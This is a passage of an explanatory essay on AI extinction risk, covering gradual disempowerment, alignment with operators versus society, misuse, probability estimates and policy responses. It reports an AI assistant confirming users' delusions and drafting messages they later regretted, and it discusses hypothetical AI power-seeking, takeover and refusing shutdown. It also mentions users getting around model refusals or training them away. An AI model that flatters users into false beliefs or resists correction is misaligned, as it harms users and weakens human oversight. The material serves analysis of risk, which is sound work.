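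That reply works better for the late stages than for the early ones. People still have nearly all their economic and political power, and they can use it to limit AI before they lose it. Jedlička is right that a forecast should include such efforts. But opposition won't necessarily make the outcome safer. Expecting advanced AI can also make governments fear falling behind a rival, which could lead them to hand machines more power sooner.

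### What people already hand over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how readily people let AI judge and decide for them. It studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

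They use "disempowerment" much more narrowly, to describe a person who ends up with false beliefs, makes moral judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. The researchers usually couldn't tell a person's values from a conversation, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion.

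A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations that clearly didn't matter, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a fairly loose test on a scale with only four levels.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
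| Signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. In some conversations, Claude agreed that a user's family or the government was spying on them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users could send word for word. Some users sent them and immediately regretted it, and the phrase "it wasn't me" appears in one summary.

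The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell why. Different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal problems.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. They were much less happy when they had already acted and regretted it. This matters because developers use people's ratings to train AI. Sharma and colleagues tested a program that Anthropic trained to predict which answers people prefer. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. So training of this kind might not create the problem, but it wouldn't remove it.

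The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. It doesn't compare Claude with friends, horoscopes or internet forums, which can also confirm delusions or give bad relationship advice. It also provides little evidence about whether humanity is losing influence over its institutions, since someone who sends a regrettable message can still work and vote. But it shows that some people willingly give up their own judgement and like the result. If that became common, fewer people would join the opposition that Jedlička expects.

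### Aligned with the operator or with society?

At each step towards gradual disempowerment, the AI involved could be working exactly as its owner intended. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish *direct alignment*, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it pursues society's goals, taking account of everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the data to make it fair. The program learns to infer race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. Ted didn't want this, so direct alignment has failed. In another, Mark builds a program to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. When he finds out that it makes politics more polarised, he doesn't change it. The program does what Mark wants but harms other people, so only social alignment has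 failed. If the polarisation had dismayed Mark, direct alignment would have failed too.

Social alignment requires some idea of what society wants, but people disagree about that. Korinek and Balwit suggest working with whatever people agree on. If nearly everyone prefers A to B and A to C, an AI should choose A, even if nobody can settle whether B is better than C. They think nearly everyone would agree that AI shouldn't cause human extinction. They also suggest that nearly everyone would oppose building AI that replaced all human labour without first making sure people had enough to live on.

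An operator has little reason to pay for social alignment, so Korinek and Balwit look to governments and social norms. They propose taxing AI that does moderate harm, banning the worst uses, and requiring impact assessments like those for motorways and airports. They would also apply some rules directly to AI systems, so that an unscrupulous company couldn't order its AI to ignore them. All this depends on governments continuing to serve their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt they will.

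### Who could safely hold such power?

A superintelligence with perfect direct alignment would make its operator more powerful than anyone in history. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think no human could plausibly be trusted with that much power. The operator wouldn't need the officials and soldiers whose refusal to obey has restrained past rulers.

Good intentions would not be enough. Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfect altruist who uses AI to give society what it wants. If the altruist misunderstands what people want, or if people change their minds, the altruist becomes a dictator unless a democratic process can correct them.

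An institution might do better than one person, but only if its members could still restrain one another. If a superintelligence obeyed the majority of a council, the majority could use it to get rid of the minority. If each member had a separate superintelligence, any one of them might try to conquer the others. As a safeguard, the AI could refuse certain orders, such as one to cancel an election. But it would then have to judge for itself which orders to refuse, and if it judged badly, it might refuse to shut down.

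Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff between the risk that a misaligned AI takes power and the risk of *misuse*, where people use an obedient AI to do terrible things. Other things being equal, making AI more obedient lowers the first risk and raises the second. Someone who wants to conquer the world with an AI, for example, needs it to follow a long plan reliably.

They think the tradeoff may be avoidable. An AI aligned with everyone's interests, rather than its operator's, would have no reason to help one group harm another. A partially aligned AI might also help if it cared enough about people not to take over but wouldn't serve a would-be dictator. An AI that shared its owner's goals at first but didn't adopt all of the owner's new goals would be harder to use for a long conquest, though it might drift away from everyone's goals.

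Many current methods increase both safety and the potential for misuse. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to somebody who wants to make a weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Anyone with enough access to a model can also remove the refusals with a little more training. Researchers can make a model more honest by changing its internal activity, but the same technique can make it more dishonest.

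Misuse is less likely than misalignment to end in extinction. A dictator needs a habitable planet and usually wants subjects, so a takeover by a person would probably leave many people alive but powerless. The main exception is someone using AI to make something that spreads out of control, such as an engineered disease.

### Aligning the institutions too

If obedient AI can serve institutions that harm people, developers might have to align AI and institutions together. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this. The levels of the "stack" are the AI system, the company that runs it, and the markets and governments around the company.

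In their main example, a person joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The system that recommends posts can't measure that, so it tracks engagement, such as her clicks and scrolling. The company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level uses a cruder stand-in than the one below it, and the final figures don't show whether she has connected with anyone.

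Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how institutions represent what people value. You can't tell from a record of choices whether someone scrolled because of friendship or addiction. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether helping a student includes giving her the answers to a take-home exam. They want *thick models of value*, which would record what people care about, their reasons, and the situations where those values apply.

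In one early attempt, researchers asked Americans how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like following the Bible. When an AI interviewer asked what they would pay attention to, they mentioned, for example, whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values would be wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map. In a representative sample, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This is encouraging evidence that people can agree about advice, though agreeing to give up money or power is much harder.

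For markets, Edelman and colleagues propose AI intermediaries that would bargain for thousands of customers at once. An intermediary might pay a social network according to whether its users had made friends rather than how long they stayed. That would give the company a reason to help users make friends, which better information alone wouldn't do. Wells Fargo's managers were told by email for years that customers didn't want the accounts, but they kept the sales targets.

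However, a measure of friendship is still a proxy, and a company that profited from raising it would look for the easiest way to do so. The intermediaries would also need customers with money to spend, so they would have little bargaining power if people lost most of their income, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The intermediaries could help most if people set them up early, while companies still competed for human customers.

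### Is alignment enough, and must it come first?

In November 2026 the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann went further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. He argues that alignment isn't well defined, because human values conflict and change over time, and AI itself may change them. He adds that even if we fixed a target, nobody could guarantee that an AI would meet it in every situation, and that society might still suffer serious harm if it did.

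The second claim rests partly on proofs that no general procedure can check, for every sufficiently complex program, whether it will always behave as required. Engineers still often verify particular programs, and Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow alignment problems. "Not solvable" therefore means that no general guarantee is possible, which is a much weaker claim than that every superintelligence will be misaligned.

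Großmann also argues that rare failures add up. If an AI fails once in ten million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails 100 times a day. The daily total matters a great deal if one failure can cause a catastrophe, and much less if people can repair each failure before the next.

The third claim is the best supported. LaCroix criticised predictive policing for relying on biased arrest records, but a study Großmann describes found that the software can go wrong even if officers accurately record the crime wherever they patrol. A district that happens to get more patrols records more crime than an equally dangerous one, so the software sends it still more patrols. In another study, groups of AI agents built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution achieved business goals better than single agents, but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that none of the studies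 of groups established that each agent was perfectly aligned initially. Still, they suggest that we can't assume a group of well-behaved agents will behave well.

Institutions can also break down when AI makes a harmless activity very easy. Anyone may send a comment to a public consultation, and officials can read a few hundred. If AI let people send millions, the consultation would stop working, even though every comment was legal and every AI had done what its user asked.

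Großmann presents this as an argument against waiting for a solution to alignment, and quotes MIRI's position that people should stop developing AI until they have one. But no tax, election or market intermediary would help against the superintelligence MIRI fears. If MIRI is right about the danger, alignment is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, and Großmann's third claim doesn't count against it. Someone who agrees with MIRI could add that an aligned superintelligence would be very good at noticing failing institutions and suggesting repairs. But an AI aligned only with its owner would make those suggestions to the owner, who might be benefiting from the failure.

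The order also depends on timing. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a superintelligence, so it could begin while researchers were still working on alignment. People who had lost their influence would then have little say in whether developers finished that work or whom the result served. Even MIRI's plan relies on institutions, since governments would probably stop AI development and keep it stopped only if they still listened to their citizens and could make agreements with one another.

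## How likely do informed people judge extinction, and why do they disagree?

Whether governments would agree to stop AI development depends partly on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Published estimates range from under 0.01 per cent to over 99 per cent, but they often concern different outcomes. Some people estimate the chance that everyone dies, while others estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses control or that its future goes badly in some other way.

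### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

In 2021 Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Joseph Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six premises and got about a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone by 2070 and that this is an existential catastrophe. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Faster AI progress alone couldn't explain the increase. The first premise is that such AI will be feasible by 2070, and even complete certainty about it would raise the product only to 7.9 per cent. He must also have raised some of the other probabilities, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

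Carlsmith gave a probability of 40 per cent to each of two premises: that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that AI's power-seeking will grow until nearly everyone has lost power. The table changes only these two probabilities.

| Safe systems are much harder to build | Power-seeking disempowers nearly everyone | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
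| 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 40% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 20.6% |

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He says his best guess moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

None of these figures is a probability of extinction. To get one, we would have to multiply again by the chance that an AI takeover kills everyone. With Greenblatt's rough figure of 25 per cent, Carlsmith's 5 per cent becomes a little over 1 per cent. This combines two people's guesses, so it isn't a forecast, but it illustrates how much lower the chance of extinction could be than the chance of takeover.

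### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many steps, hesitates to call any of them nearly certain, and so gets a low probability for almost anything. Six premises at 90 per cent each, multiplied together, give only 53 per cent. To reach the 90 per cent that MIRI's leaders estimate, six premises would have to average about 98 per cent. MIRI avoids this problem by treating disaster as the default outcome and asking how likely it is that something will prevent it.

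The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of four safeguards has a 90 per cent chance of failing, and if it isn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. If we don't know which is true, any one safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and multiplying the four chances together gives about 6 per cent. But the chance that all four fail is about 33 per cent, because they tend to fail together if AI is hard to control.

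Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, since each of his figures assumes the earlier premises are true. Once we learn that the first safeguard has failed, the chance that the second will fail rises from 50 to 82 per cent. But it is hard to imagine having learned something we haven't, so people may adjust too little. Carlsmith also accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, and would add a percentage point or two for that. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent, though he admits he was already used to the longer version.

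A single direct guess has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also thinks his figures might be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

### A number nobody can check

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is the best-known scientist to give a figure. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he told the Guardian in October 2026 that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had objected the month before that the figure wasn't based on science or research, and that it wasn't scientific just because a scientist said it. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting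 anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10 per cent chance of overturning.

Huang has a point, because no species has built another more intelligent than itself. There are therefore no past cases to count, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. Hinton largely concedes this. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that on the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026 he called 10 per cent a not unreasonable guess but said that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate. He also thought it would be silly to say 1 per cent. The comparison with a car works only if the chance is somewhere near 10 per cent, since people do get into cars that have a tiny chance of overturning.

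The best defence of such guesses is that nobody can avoid making them. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of researchers that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on a guess about its dangers, and that it is better to state the guess openly. She doesn't consider the researchers' forecasts reliable, but she thinks they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

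### What individuals have said

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond soon and aggressively. Soares told The Times that it was "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him, according to the profile *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as The News International reported in *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%.

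*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from about a dozen prominent people. The lowest, less than 0.01 per cent, is from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the highest, 99.9 per cent, is from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The list comes with a warning that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe. Christiano's 46 per cent, for instance, comes from a 2023 post, where it was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20 per cent.

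Even specialists confuse extinction with existential catastrophe, which includes futures where people survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Toby Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord was estimating existential catastrophe over a century. Hinton's figures also vary with the wording. He has given a 10 per cent chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" within 20 years, but in April 2024 he put "the existential threat" at more than 50 per cent.

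### What surveys have found

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each person answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Because the questions also covered disempowerment, someone who thought extinction impossible could still give a high probability. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about extinction alone. Their participants included *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

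The most recent large study surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who answer new questions every month or so. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results for May and June 2026. They concern yet another outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median estimate |
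|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Failure to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% |
| AI experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
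| AI experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The AI researchers who were asked about extinction or disempowerment from failing to control AI gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about the same outcomes from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one way that AI could cause those outcomes and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each question, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the difference shows how much the answers depend on wording. The average for the broader question was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

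The 2026 figures put an upper limit on the chance of extinction that the same people could consistently give, though they aren't estimates of extinction. Anyone who gives a 10 per cent chance to a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity can give at most a 10 per cent chance to a catastrophe of that kind that kills everyone. The limit doesn't apply to slow extinction, for example through falling birth rates.

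In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts' median risk estimate is five times higher in the rapid scenario, so much of the disagreement about risk may be about how fast AI will progress. Progress was already near the top of what the panel expected. In the previous round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before that round closed. The same experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and 57.5 per cent of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, which is compatible with assigning disaster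 a probability of a few per cent.

The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question like the first one for AI researchers to people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard. Before the talk began, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. Some critics suspected that worried people had also been more willing to take part in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, and that the median was still 5 per cent among people who had given the subject little or no thought. That is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it also means that many of the answers were first impressions.

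### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where optimists and pessimists diverge, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, including unspoken ones, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other.

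For each of these pairs, the models searched for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The table compares the kinds of premise people used with the kinds they disagreed about. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
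| Facts about the past and present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and believes good AI systems will protect people from bad ones, as spam filters do. Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance after a mistake, and that keeping a self-modifying system safe forever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug. More generally, optimists tend to see AI as designed by its makers, while pessimists tend to think its abilities and goals emerge in ways its makers can't foresee.

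Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted, though this tested the extraction and not the sorting of disagreements. Guests on one podcast also aren't typical of experts. But an earlier project in which sceptics and worried experts debated for months likewise found that they differed mainly over forecasts and causes, and the debates brought them little closer. The low share for values needs careful reading, because people who agree that extinction would be terrible, and even that its chance is 5 per cent, can still disagree about whether the benefits of AI are worth that risk.

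Experts may also disagree because some are less familiar with the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that we can always turn it off. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety research, and 63 per cent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

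Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. It might, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. The survey had a 10 per cent response rate, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. People who know the term "instrumental convergence" can still dispute whether the argument behind it works, as Gallow and Thorstad do.

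### Why 1 per cent might be enough

A risk doesn't have to be likely to deserve priority. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million

A 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many people as died in the Second World War. This figure is an average weighted by probability, since in reality either everyone or no one would die this way. A policy that lowered the chance from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save 8.2 million expected lives, which could justify a great deal of spending. Some philosophers would also count all the people who would never be born, which would make the total far larger.

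One reply is that the argument depends on the 1 per cent figure. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths falls to 8,200, and nobody can prove which figure is closer. Philosophers also worry about *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. If you multiply the reward by its probability, a large enough promise outweighs any doubt, so anyone willing to make one could take your money. Many conclude that we should ignore extremely small probabilities, or at least those without evidence behind them. Pascal's mugging is a serious problem for arguments that multiply a minute chance by trillions of future people. It is less of a problem at 1 per cent, a risk nobody would accept on a flight, but it is still a reason to ask where the 1 per cent came from.

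The calculation also leaves out the downsides of reducing the risk. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, and delaying AI that could cure some of their diseases would lead to more deaths. Supporters of a pause have to argue that it would reduce the risk enough to outweigh those deaths.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that other critics say speculation about extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does through discrimination, loss of privacy and bad working conditions. Researchers seem to worry about both. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent thought that AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent thought the same of worsening inequality. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the public is distracted in this way, in experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading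 about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments don't show whether legislators, who have limited time, or charities, which have limited money, are equally able to deal with both.

### Statements, promises and proposals

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Signing didn't commit anyone to a probability or a policy, and all three companies kept building more powerful systems. Their leaders may think the benefits justify the risk, or that less careful rivals would go ahead without them.

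The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, organised a more demanding statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

Hinton spoke at a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026, and Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his warning that AI might derive subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people". Two weeks later, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. Reuters reported in December that six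 companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but said this measure would be easy to game, the problem the French teacher's employer had with the vocabulary test. These proposals respond to a possible loss of control and, unlike the 2023 statement, don't depend on anyone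 believing that it would end in extinction.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also think that how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would be useful on almost anyone's forecast. MIRI would answer that such defences can't stop a superintelligence, so how much to rely on them depends on whether, and how soon, one could exist.
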